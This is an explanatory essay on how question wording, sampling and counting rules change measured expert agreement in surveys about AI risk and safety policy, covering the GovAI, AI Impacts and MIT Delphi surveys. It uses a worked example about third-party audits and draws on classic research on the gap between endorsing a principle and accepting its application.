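# How Question Wording and Specificity Affect Measured Expert Agreement on AI Risk and Policy

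## How experts are surveyed about AI and how agreement is counted

Surveys of expert opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) question people who build, study or govern AI systems. Some ask how likely AI is to cause a given harm, or when it will reach a given level of ability. Others ask what companies and governments should do. Hard data on many of the risks is scarce, so the results are widely cited, often as a single percentage. These percentages are difficult to reconcile with one another.

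In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran a survey about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 98% of respondents backed certain safety practices, including assessing a model's risks before release and letting outsiders audit it. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worries them most, and only 3% named existential risks (threats to the survival or long-term future of humanity). AI Impacts, a research project that has polled researchers who have published AI papers since 2016, asked in December 2024 for the probability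 that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, 51% of the researchers who answered put it at 10% or more.

These figures are logically compatible, since a researcher can want outside audits, give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry most about deepfakes. But they leave very different impressions of the field. To judge how much of the difference comes from wording, it helps to know whom each survey reached and how its organisers turned the answers into a percentage.

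### Four ways of finding experts

Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so anyone who runs a survey first has to decide who counts as one.

AI Impacts chooses whom to survey by publication record. According to its methods *FAQ*, the organisers write individually to every author who has published at a set of leading venues and whose contact details they can find. They used two venues before 2023 and have since used six: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They pay respondents (about $50 each in 2023), send many reminders, and test the questions beforehand on people who think aloud while answering. Most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so the number of answers behind a single result is usually well below the total number of respondents.

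AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives those headline counts: 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. (The same page bills the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right given the 2,778 of the year before.)

This method uses a public rule and prevents the organisers from hand-picking people whose views they like. But publishing at a machine-learning conference is only a rough proxy for knowing about AI risk or policy. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample because those companies publish less and less at the six venues, according to the survey team, as reported by Portfolio. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article on the 2023 round, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised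 the list of venues for leaving out FAccT and AIES, the conferences where researchers on AI ethics publish.

GovAI chose its experts by judgement, which survey researchers call purposive sampling. Schuett and colleagues picked relevant sectors (AGI companies, academia, civil society and a residual group that included government), then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation. They also added some individuals from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by publications and role, and considered who was available and willing to take part. During the survey period, they held a one-hour online workshop for the same invitees on how to create and implement safety practices. At the workshop, they reminded the 21 attendees to fill in the questionnaire.

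Members of a panel like this will know what a "dangerous capabilities evaluation" is, while a random author at a machine-learning conference might not. They were also selected for their work on AGI safety and governance, so they probably favour safety practices more than their colleagues do. The 98% therefore describes opinion in that group, not among AI researchers in general.

A Delphi study also uses a hand-picked panel but surveys it more than once. The largest on AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts on 24 categories of risk in three rounds in late 2025. It came out of two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In each round, the experts gave ratings and reasons, saw their peers' answers, and could revise their own earlier ratings. The whole process was anonymous. The panel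 included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists from 37 countries, according to IDM's news report on the study, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

Saeri and colleagues give two reasons for the repeated rounds. Experts can learn from one another's arguments without knowing whose they are, so status influences them less. Some disagreement also arises only because two people read a definition differently, and it disappears once they notice this. Both reasons seem sound, but they mean that the final numbers measure agreement after discussion. By the last round each expert has seen the group's answers, so the 272 ratings are not independent, and some of the movement may just be drift towards the middle. The process also doesn't guarantee agreement. When the experts chose their top three concerns from the 24 categories, the most popular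 one, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%, as IDM reported.

The fourth method is a standing panel of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with a strong forecasting record. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. A standing panel makes changes in opinion easier to detect, because a difference between waves is less likely to come from a change in respondents than when each round recruits new people. Forecasts with near dates can also eventually be checked against events. However, the panel is partly self-selected, because its members must be willing to make forecasts every month.

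### The main surveys side by side

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety concepts and their reactions to arguments about risk.

| Survey | Population | Date | Respondents | Response rate | Type of question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI (Schuett and colleagues) | Experts chosen by judgement from AGI companies, academia, civil society and elsewhere | 26 April–8 May 2023 | 51 | 55.4% | Agreement with 50 statements |
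| AI Impacts, 2023 round (AI Impacts) | Authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Probabilities, dates, levels of concern |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round (Portfolio) | Authors at the same six venues | December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 analysed, from 2,052 replies | 10% | Nearly the same questions |
| O'Donovan survey (O'Donovan and colleagues) | AI researchers | Preprint March 2026 | More than 4,000 | 4%, according to AI Impacts | Attitudes, plus an open question |
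| Field | AI experts | Published 2025 | 111 | – | Familiarity with concepts, agreement with statements |
| MIT Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | Experts chosen for a panel | Late 2025 | 272 | – | Repeated ratings of 24 risks |
| LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | Standing panel of experts and forecasters | Monthly; eighth wave April–May 2026 | – | – | Forecasts |

The response rates in the table are less comparable than they look because they were calculated differently. GovAI's 55.4% is 51 replies from 92 invitations. For its 2023 round, AI Impacts sent 20,066 emails, of which 1,607 failed to arrive. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) divides the 2,778 replies by the 18,459 emails that arrived, which gives 15%; dividing by all emails sent would give just under 14%. In 2024, Portfolio reports, there were 2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses, about 10%, but the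 organisers then removed the people they had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 replies for analysis. Dividing 1,580 by 19,874 gives 8%, which is probably too low because the addresses presumably include people who were invited by mistake and never replied.

The 4% for the O'Donovan survey needs a caveat because it comes from a rival, AI Impacts, which cites it while arguing that its own methods are better. AI Impacts adds that O'Donovan and colleagues apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires and were not transparent about how they chose the population. O'Donovan and colleagues, in turn, object that surveys asking for the probability of a catastrophe mask the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science.

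Response rates of 10% or 15% are roughly what one should expect for surveys this large. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could be expected to get about 10%. A response rate only measures how many of the people invited replied. GovAI got replies from more than half of a list it drew up itself, while AI Impacts got replies from a small fraction of a list it compiled by rule. Which survey deserves more trust depends on whose opinion one wants to know.

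AI Impacts published the 2024 round of its survey more than 18 months after researchers answered it, so the results show what they thought at the end of 2024 and may not match their current views.

### From answers to a percentage

The GovAI survey illustrates how surveys measure expert agreement. Respondents read a statement about what AGI companies should do and chose "strongly disagree", "somewhat disagree", "neither agree nor disagree", "somewhat agree", "strongly agree" or "I don't know". A question or statement like this, together with its answer options, is called an item.

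The agreement rate is the share of respondents who choose "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree". It is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish weak agreement from strong agreement. One survey of 51 people produced two different figures of 98%. The first is an agreement rate, which means that all but one respondent agreed. The second is the share of practices, 49 of 50, with which more than half of the respondents agreed. Someone who remembers only "98%" and "consensus" may wrongly believe that nearly everyone agreed with nearly everything.

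To capture some of how strongly respondents felt, Schuett and colleagues also scored each answer from -2 for "strongly disagree" through 0 for "neither" to 2 for "strongly agree", and averaged the scores. Averaging treats the step from "somewhat" to "strongly" as equal to the step from "neither" to "somewhat". The mean can also rank statements differently from the agreement rate. If ten people all somewhat agree with a statement, the agreement rate is 100% and the mean is 1.0. If seven strongly agree and three somewhat disagree, the agreement rate falls to 70% but the mean rises to 1.1.

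The means exclude "I don't know" answers because they have no value on the scale from -2 to 2, while the percentages choosing each answer include them. This choice is defensible, but the two statistics for an item then describe different sets of people, and for some items the difference is large.

The item "notify other labs" had the lowest mean of all 50. Of those who answered it, 13.2% disagreed, 28.9% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 15.8% did not know, which leaves 42.1% who agreed. These percentages fit a total of 38 answers, which is plausible because 20 of the 50 items were optional and some respondents skipped them. Assuming 38 answers, the counts are as follows.

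| Answer | People | Share of all 38 answers | Share without "don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somewhat or strongly agree | 16 | 42.1% | 50.0% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 11 | 28.9% | 34.4% |
| Somewhat or strongly disagree | 5 | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| I don't know | 6 | 15.8% | – |

The same 16 people are 42% of everyone who answered, or 50% of those who gave an answer on the scale. Someone who wanted to report more agreement could also exclude the neutral answers and say that 76% of those who took a side were in favour (16 of 21). All three figures are correct, but each needs to be reported with the rule used to calculate it. With so few people, one changed answer moves the first figure by 2.6 points.

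The mean score was 0.4 after rounding, which implies a total of 12 to 14 points across the 32 scored answers. If all 16 supporters had chosen "somewhat agree" and all 5 opponents "somewhat disagree", the total would have been 11. Strong supporters therefore outnumbered strong opponents by only one, two or three people.

Whether "don't know" answers are counted can shift the result further. For the item on enterprise risk management (managing risk across a whole company), 25.5% of respondents did not know and 11.8% were neutral, so at most 62.7% can have agreed. Excluding the "don't know" answers raises that maximum to 84%. A high rate of "don't know" might mean that the term was obscure, or that respondents knew the practice but could not judge its merits, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone. Neutral answers are similarly ambiguous. Some people choose the neutral option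 because they find the arguments evenly balanced, others perhaps because they don't want to admit they have no opinion.

Surveys that ask for probabilities have no agreement rate in this sense. Their organisers usually report the median (the middle answer) or the mean. For the general question about extinction or disempowerment in the 2024 round of AI Impacts, Portfolio gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher numbers, which raise the mean but not the median. In the MIT Delphi study, the published probabilities are panel means. A mean of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone says 20%, or from one in which a fifth say 100% and the rest say 0%. It would be natural to say that the experts agree only in the first case.

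### The dispute over who answers

These calculations don't account for who responds. The sharpest criticism of the AI Impacts survey has been that the wrong people answer it, partly because of the questions it asks.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them seemed to him to come from the perspective of people already convinced of existential risk, and that some required him to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Mitchell, who was also invited, did not reply.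 She suspects that such surveys attract junior people, who receive less email, and people who are eager to share their views. Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival.

Dietterich's case combines a complaint about framing with one about self-selection, which occurs when people's opinions affect whether they take part. He stayed out because of how the organisers had phrased the questions.

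In its reply, AI Impacts deals mostly with self-selection. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts also considers a worst case in which the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were all less concerned than those who answered it. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

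That calculation deals with drop-out, but not with the 85% who never started the survey, who are the people Dietterich and Mitchell have in mind. The best evidence AI Impacts offers about them is indirect. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm, yet their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

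This is a good test, and its result makes it hard to argue that the 5% comes from committed worriers. But it misses researchers who know the debate well, think the whole question is misconceived and discard the invitation, since they appear in neither group. AI Impacts concedes that such people exist. In 2024 it gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 used it, and 2 of them said one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve volunteers out of tens of thousands of invitations cannot show how common that attitude is.

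In 2023, half of the answers put the risk at 5% or more. If only a third of the invited researchers held that view, they would have had to reply at twice the rate of everyone else, around 22% against 11%, to supply half of the answers. By comparison, AI Impacts found that women replied at about 66% of the average rate and that people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia replied at 84% of it. A twofold gap caused by opinion alone would be surprising, because the invitation never mentioned risk. A smaller gap is plausible, and the true median could well be somewhat lower than 5%. It could also be higher, since respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher risk estimates than the rest and were underrepresented.

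*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI experts may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This concern can coexist with the suspicion that the surveys tilt towards alarm, because people who expect AI to become extremely capable have more reason both to hope and to worry than people who expect it to stall.

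AI Impacts has a weaker reply to criticism of its framing. It notes that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction, and that it asks about several topics in more than one wording because it knows that answers shift. Katja Grace, who leads the project, told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern. Dietterich would rather see money spent on careful analysis of each risk, and doubts that respondents do any such analysis before giving a number. Better sampling cannot resolve that disagreement, because it is about whether the question is worth asking in this form.

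### Why a gap between surveys does not isolate wording

Survey results can change with the wording of a question or with the people who answer it, and when both differ, it is impossible to tell from the results alone which was responsible. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered, before the event, a question taken almost word for word from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the Harvard audience, the median fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%.

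The organisers had added a short parenthesis to the question containing the word "unimpeded". The comparison cannot show how much of the tenfold rise, if any, was due to the parenthesis, because the two surveys also differed in other ways. The paper notes that the event's attendees had chosen to come to an event on the subject, came from a different population, picked a band instead of typing a number as the researchers had, and answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably.

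The same caution applies to comparing the 98% with the 3%. The GovAI respondents were specialists in AGI safety and governance who rated proposals on a scale. The O'Donovan respondents were AI researchers in general, who could name one worry in their own words. Portfolio similarly notes that the 3% and the AI Impacts figures come from different samples and methods, so one does not refute the other. It would also be hasty to conclude that the open question caused the low number, because the GovAI panel might have named existential risk far more often in response to the same question.

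A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is phrased. Detecting one requires comparable groups of respondents, which random assignment provides. AI Impacts already uses this method on a small scale. In 2023, its respondents each received one of three versions of the extinction question at random. One version asked about future AI advances in general, another specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. Any difference between the groups beyond sampling noise must come from the wording. AI Impacts reports that the medians were all 5% or 10%.

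Matching results from different groups need the same care. If a less worried group is asked a more alarming question, the two effects can cancel out, and the surveys will seem to confirm each other.

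## Why a general statement can gather more agreement than any specific version of it

A general statement, such as "AI companies should commission third-party audits," endorses a goal or a type of measure without specifying who does what, when, at what threshold or at what cost. A specific version fixes some or all of these details, such as who chooses the auditor and what happens if the findings are bad. General statements often get more agreement, sometimes probably because experts support safety in the abstract but back away once it starts to bind anyone. The same gap can also appear among experts whose views are firm and consistent.

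### A worked example with three kinds of audit

Suppose a third-party audit can take three forms. In version A, the company picks the auditor. In version B, a licensed auditor reports to a regulator. In version C, the regulator may block the model's release. A hundred imaginary experts hold these views:

| Number of experts | Accept A | Accept B | Accept C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | yes | no | no |
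| 25 | yes | yes | no |
| 20 | no | yes | yes |
| 15 | no | no | yes |
| 10 | no | no | no |
| **Total accepting** | **55** | **45** | **35** |

Each of these positions is understandable. The 30 who accept only A may distrust regulators, while the 15 who accept only C may think that an audit with no power to stop a release provides only false reassurance.

If a survey asks all hundred experts whether AI companies should commission third-party audits, without giving details, the answers depend on what each expert imagines. If every expert who accepts at least one version thinks of a version they accept, 90 agree. If each expert thinks of one of the three versions at random, those who accept one version agree a third of the time and those who accept two agree two-thirds of the time, so 45 agree on average. If experts agree only when they find all three versions acceptable, nobody agrees, because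 nobody accepts all three.

The same hundred people, with the same opinions, therefore produce 90%, 45% or 0% agreement with the general statement, depending on how they read it. Agreement is higher than the 55% that version A gets by itself only under the charitable reading, in which people fill in the missing details with something they like.

This holds beyond the invented numbers. Agreement with a general statement is a sum over the versions:

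agreement = Σ (share who imagine version *v*) × (share of those people who accept *v*)

If the version people imagine doesn't depend on which versions they accept, the second term is the ordinary support for each version. The sum is then a weighted average of 55, 45 and 35, which can't exceed 55. A vague statement can therefore get more agreement than the most popular version only if people are more likely to imagine a version when they accept it.

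A fairly small share of charitable readers can be enough, though. Suppose some experts read the statement charitably, some agree only if they accept every version, and the rest imagine a version at random, with each habit equally common in all five groups. Agreement is then 45% plus 45 percentage points times the difference between the charitable share and the insistent share. If no readers are insistent, agreement with the general statement passes 55% when 23% of readers are charitable. If 20% are insistent, 43% must be charitable to pass the same level.

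The example also shows that a specific statement can get more agreement than a general one. An expert who pictures a regulator blocking releases when asked about "audits" may reject the general statement but accept version A, because it spells out a mild policy. So agreement often falls when details are added, but not always.

When a proposal becomes more detailed, it loses support from people who find it too weak as well as from people who find it too strong. A dislike of tougher rules therefore explains only part of the fall. A proposal's stringency, meaning how much it demands of those it binds, is separate from how detailed it is. Support in the table declines from A to C as the audits get stricter, but 35 of the 45 experts who reject A accept a stricter version.

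The 90% figure correctly measures the share of experts who would accept some form of audit. It is misleading to cite it as support for version C, which 55 of those 90 people reject.

Bobo's *Racial Attitudes and Relations at the Close of the Twentieth Century* describes broad American support for racial integration, but notes that the word meant different things to different people. Most White Americans were open to having a small number of Black neighbours but preferred a neighbourhood that was overwhelmingly White. Black Americans also preferred integrated neighbourhoods, but wanted a substantial number of Black residents, more than most Whites were comfortable with. Both groups could sincerely say they supported "integration" while wanting different neighbourhoods.

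Everyday words cause the same problem. GESIS (2019), a German social-science institute, warns in slides on question writing that a question about attending "cultural events" will make some people think only of theatre and others only of pop concerts.

Researchers can test whether imagined versions explain a gap by asking the same people about the general statement and all the specific versions. In the example, everyone who agrees with the general statement accepts at least one version. If a real survey found that 90% of respondents agreed with the general statement but only 70% accepted any listed version, at least 20% would have agreed with the general statement and rejected every listed version. They may have had in mind a form of audit that the list omitted. If not, something other than imagined versions must explain their agreement.

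### Missing costs and built-in conclusions

One possible reason is that the general statement mentions a benefit but no drawbacks. An expert may picture version A quite precisely and still agree to the benefit without thinking about the months it adds to a release or the engineers it takes away from other work.

This differs from imagining a favourable version, and researchers can separate the two by showing everyone version A in full, then telling a random half that it delays each release by three months. Since everyone is judging the same audit, a lower agreement rate in the informed half must come from learning about the delay.

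Mentioning the downsides of not acting can also reduce opposition to a policy. In one poll on requiring insurance policies to cover maternity care, interviewers told supporters that some people would have to pay for benefits they don't use, and 28% of them switched to opposition, "don't know" or a refusal to answer. Interviewers told opponents that without the requirement, policies with this coverage would become unaffordable for some people who need them, and 43% of them abandoned their position. Some respondents may have changed their answers out of politeness to an interviewer who had just given a counterargument. Still, the results suggest that a question that mentions only the downsides of acting is no more neutral than one that mentions no downsides. A question about delaying a release should arguably mention what might go wrong without the delay.

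Qualifiers such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "reasonable" put the conclusion into the statement. A respondent can hardly disagree that companies should commission *appropriate* audits, because that would mean saying companies shouldn't do what is appropriate.

In the audit example, the word "appropriate" more or less forces experts into the charitable reading. Each expert who accepts one of the three versions can take "appropriate" to mean that version, so 90% agree. The ten who reject all three could also agree, on the grounds that the appropriate number of audits is zero. Agreement could therefore reach 100% even if the experts shared no view about audits.

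Researchers could test the effect of "appropriate" by deleting it for a random half of respondents and changing nothing else. Lower agreement in that half would show that the word was adding to the agreement. They could also ask respondents afterwards what they took the word to mean. If the answers are similar, the word probably did not hide disagreement.

### Agreeing from habit, politeness or haste

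Some respondents tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The explanations so far assume that people are responding to the content.

Researchers can measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, by showing a random half of respondents a claim and the other half its negation. Someone who believes the claim should endorse it and reject its negation. If more people endorse the claim than reject its negation, the difference is a measure of acquiescence.

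*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* revisits an experiment of this kind by Hill and Roberts, who gave an American online sample true and false claims about the 2016 presidential election. The original data showed a difference of about 15 percentage points. A repeat in August 2025 found a difference of about 12 points among 2,193 people on the same commercial platform, and another found only about 5 points among 3,036 people on a better-quality panel.

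The same work addresses a result that would have been a problem for surveys of experts. After Hill and Roberts corrected a coding error, their data appeared to show, contrary to decades of earlier research, that people with postgraduate degrees acquiesced the most. The pattern recurred on the original platform but not on the better panel. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* attributes it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom presumably claimed degrees they didn't have.

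The 5-point figure is hard to apply to experts rating safety measures, since the experiments asked members of the public about factual claims. But as a rough guide, the experiments suggest that acquiescence among careful respondents is too small to raise agreement from 55% to 90%.

Acquiescence widens the gap only if it raises agreement with the general statement more than agreement with the specific ones. If it adds 5 points to each, the gap stays the same. People plausibly acquiesce more readily to vague statements, which give a doubtful reader less to object to, but this needs its own test. A survey could reverse both the general and the specific statement and check whether the reversal changes agreement more for the general one.

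Social desirability is the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good. An employee of an AI company may be reluctant to oppose safety audits, even in a questionnaire. Reversing the statement won't remove this motive, because a respondent who wants to look responsible will reject "companies should not commission audits" just as readily.

If agreement with a socially approved statement falls when people can answer more privately, they were probably agreeing partly for the sake of appearances. *Privacy and the Expression of White Racial Attitudes* describes an experiment that varied privacy among 1,796 people in Detroit in 1994. Some answered every question aloud to an interviewer, some met an interviewer but filled in some of the racial questions themselves, and some returned a questionnaire by post.

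Another approach resembles a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list they accept without saying which. Researchers used such a design with 8,290 people in seven countries and found that respondents systematically under-reported belief in conspiracy theories when asked openly. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, inflates measured belief in the same sort of claim, so the two biases can partly cancel out. Social pressure and acquiescence would more likely both inflate agreement with a statement in favour of AI safety, at least where supporting safety is the respectable position. Among researchers who find talk of extinction embarrassing, social pressure could instead lower reported agreement.

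Haste can also raise agreement. Someone rating dozens of statements may stop weighing them and click "somewhat agree" down the page. The signs are long runs of identical answers, implausibly fast completion, and agreement that rises towards the end of a questionnaire even when the items are in random order. Attention checks catch some of this, but *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* found that they didn't fully correct the data from the platform with poorer data quality.

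A respondent who gives every statement the same answer narrows the gap in agreement between general and specific statements, because both get identical ratings. Respondents who rush can produce a gap only when the detailed statement prompts them to think or to choose "I don't know". Low effort therefore explains high agreement with everything better than it explains a large gap between general and specific statements.

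### Principle and application among American voters

Survey researchers have studied the gap between abstract principles and their application for more than sixty years, mostly outside AI. In a classic study, *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) examined whether citizens agree on the basic principles of democracy. Political theorists of the time commonly held that a democracy can't survive without this agreement.

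Interviewers asked a random 1% of the registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, whether they agreed with five general statements, such as "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy" and "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions". Agreement ranged from 94.7% to 98.0%.

The same voters also heard ten statements that applied the principles to specific cases. Three of them addressed whether only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-supported projects, whether a Communist who had legally won the election for mayor should be kept out of office, and whether someone may give a speech against churches and religion. For each of the ten, fewer than 90% of voters in each town gave the answer consistent with the principles. Opinion in both towns was closer to an even split than to unanimity on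 six of the statements. Majorities gave the answer that contradicted the principles on four statements in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee.

The more educated voters gave more democratic answers on every statement, but 75.8% of them in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee still wanted only taxpayers to vote in the referendum. Roughly 95% of the whole sample endorsed an equal chance for every citizen. If the educated Ann Arbor voters did so at about the same rate, at least seven in ten of them held both views.

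In the audit example, an expert can consistently agree that "companies should commission audits" and reject version C, because the general statement can be true if *some* form of audit is a good idea. By contrast, the principle in Prothro and Grigg's syllogism applies to *all* citizens: every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy; people who pay no tax are citizens; so they should be allowed to vote in the referendum. Anyone who accepts the principle but rejects the conclusion has either contradicted themselves or had an unstated exception in mind when agreeing.

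Statements about AI safety can often be read either as general rules or as rules without exceptions. "AI companies should assess risks before releasing a model" might mean that companies should usually do this in some way, or that they should do it for every model. Someone who agrees with the statement but later rejects an assessment for small models may be inconsistent, or may have taken the statement to mean "usually".

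Acquiescence might explain part of the Prothro and Grigg result. Agreeing was the democratic answer to all five general statements, but disagreeing was the democratic answer to six of the ten specific ones. Habitual agreement would therefore raise the general scores and lower many of the specific ones, exaggerating the gap.

But this can't explain the whole difference. Agreement was the democratic answer for four of the specific statements, as it was for the principles. One was about the right of a doctors' organisation to get its members to vote as a bloc. The others were about the right to give speeches against religion, for government ownership of railways and big industries, and, as an admitted Communist, for Communism. None of the four reached 90% agreement either, and three of them were among the six statements on which opinion was closest to an even split.

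The three statements about speeches are roughly equally specific, and each describes someone who wants to make a speech in the respondent's own city. Support for the speech about government ownership was above 75% in both towns, while support for the speech against religion and the Communist's speech fell below that. The statements differed too little in specificity to explain this gap, but people's feelings about the speaker and the message varied.

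### Whether the applied item measures something else

The main objection to such comparisons is that a voter who would silence a Communist may be expressing a view about Communists and hardly thinking about free speech. The general and applied items would then measure different attitudes, and comparing their percentages would show little about how firmly people hold the principle.

Prothro and Grigg partly accept this. They write that varying interpretations "undoubtedly influenced the results", and infer that people who denied Communists free speech were reacting against Communism. They argue in defence that citizens in real politics also have to decide about questions that mean different things to different people. They add that they had set out to study the opinions, whatever lay behind them. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, sought to cast doubt on the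 study's theoretical and empirical soundness.

The seriousness of the objection depends on the survey's purpose. A question about letting a regulator block releases measures trust in regulators as well as opinion about audits. This makes the answers harder to interpret for someone who wants to know whether experts value outside scrutiny. But a legislator drafting a bill that involves a regulator needs to know about both, since both will affect how people respond to the bill. A survey could separate the two by keeping the audit the same and varying who has the power to act on it.

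People's answers to specific questions also don't necessarily reflect their true opinions better than their answers to general ones. In Tallahassee, 42.0% of respondents said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had campaigned for that office a few months before the survey, and White residents had made no effort to obstruct him. Their behaviour was closer to the general principle than to the specific answer. Prothro and Grigg suggest that many people with undemocratic opinions are too apathetic to act on them.

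Researchers on racial attitudes later studied this gap directly. Dixon, Durrheim and Thomae review their work in *The principle-implementation gap in attitudes towards racial inequality*. White Americans, these studies found, accept equality as an ideal but reject interventions meant to achieve it. In the longest trend, reported by Bobo, 68% of White Americans in the early 1940s said that Black and White children should go to separate schools, and by 1995, 96% said they should go to the same ones. But White respondents were less willing to send their own children to an integrated school the higher the proposed share of Black pupils.

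That last comparison comes close to isolating stringency, since the questions differ mainly in a number. Bobo's evidence on policy also shows that a concrete proposal can be popular. Outreach, special recruitment and programmes to help minorities compete were reasonably popular, whereas both White and Black Americans rejected quotas. A recruitment programme is no vaguer than a quota, but it is less demanding and doesn't require giving one person preference over another.

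An analysis of national surveys on racial integration found that well-educated White respondents were more tolerant on an abstract measure but not on an applied one, and were no better at applying their abstract position. Between 1964 and 1972 they adopted the principle faster than other people, but there was no clear sign that they adopted its applications faster. These findings count against Prothro and Grigg's earlier conclusion that educated people support democratic principles more because they better understand what the principles imply. If that were the reason, experts might show a smaller gap than the public between support for a principle and support for its applications. Education may instead teach people which general statements to endorse, so a panel of specialists may show the gap too. However, specialists in AI governance have usually thought about the particular measures in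 a way that the respondents of 1964 perhaps had not.

Most of these comparisons use group percentages, which can hide how each person's answers differ. If 90% back a principle and 50% back a policy, the 50% could include some of the people who rejected the principle. *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans' Diversity Attitudes* (2024) avoids this by measuring the difference between each respondent's support for diversity in principle and their support for policies to promote it. An expert survey could do the same if it asked everyone both kinds of question. But people who have just endorsed a principle may try to look consistent when asked about the policy, which would make the gap seem smaller than it is.

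### Abstract questions in expert panels

In *Improving the question formulation in Delphi-like surveys*, Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues (2020) looked for effects of abstract language among experts, using about 32,000 observations. According to Steinbeis-SIBE's *Meta study on the Delphi method published*, the data came from 33 multi-round Delphi studies with almost 2,000 experts from more than 50 countries.

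Abstract language led to less extreme answers and less variation between panellists. Delphi studies often treat a narrow spread of answers as a sign of consensus, so an abstract question could make a panel look more united than a concrete one would. Markmann and colleagues describe the effect as a loss of clarity in the experts' assessments, which fits the idea that people unsure what a question means stay near the middle of the scale.

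This is good evidence that wording affects experts' answers, but it doesn't establish that abstract statements get higher agreement rates. The spread of answers can narrow without agreement rising. An expert who moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" narrows the spread without changing the agreement rate, and one who moves from "somewhat agree" to the neutral option may narrow the spread while lowering the rate. The questions also asked experts to assess possible future developments, not to endorse a safety measure. Because the analysis drew on existing studies, the abstract questions may have differed from the concrete ones in subject as well as wording.

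Answers varied less on long questions, as they did on abstract ones. This complicates any comparison between a general statement and a specific one, because adding an auditor, a threshold and a deadline makes a statement both more concrete and longer. The concreteness should make experts' answers vary more, but the extra length should have the opposite effect.

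## The 2023 survey of 50 safety practices for AI companies

The GovAI survey is the best-documented case of experts agreeing on general statements about AI safety. Schuett and colleagues published the wording of all 50 items and the number of people who chose each answer, so anyone can check what the experts agreed on. The 51 respondents answered in April and May 2023, months before AI companies began to publish policies on when they would stop developing a dangerous model.

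On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with an item. Only 103 of the 2,285 ratings (4.5%), counting "I don't know", expressed disagreement. Agreement reached 98% on seven items: risk assessments before deployment, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models, safety restrictions, red teaming (getting outsiders to attack a model or trick it into misbehaving), monitoring of deployed systems, and internal review of research before publication.

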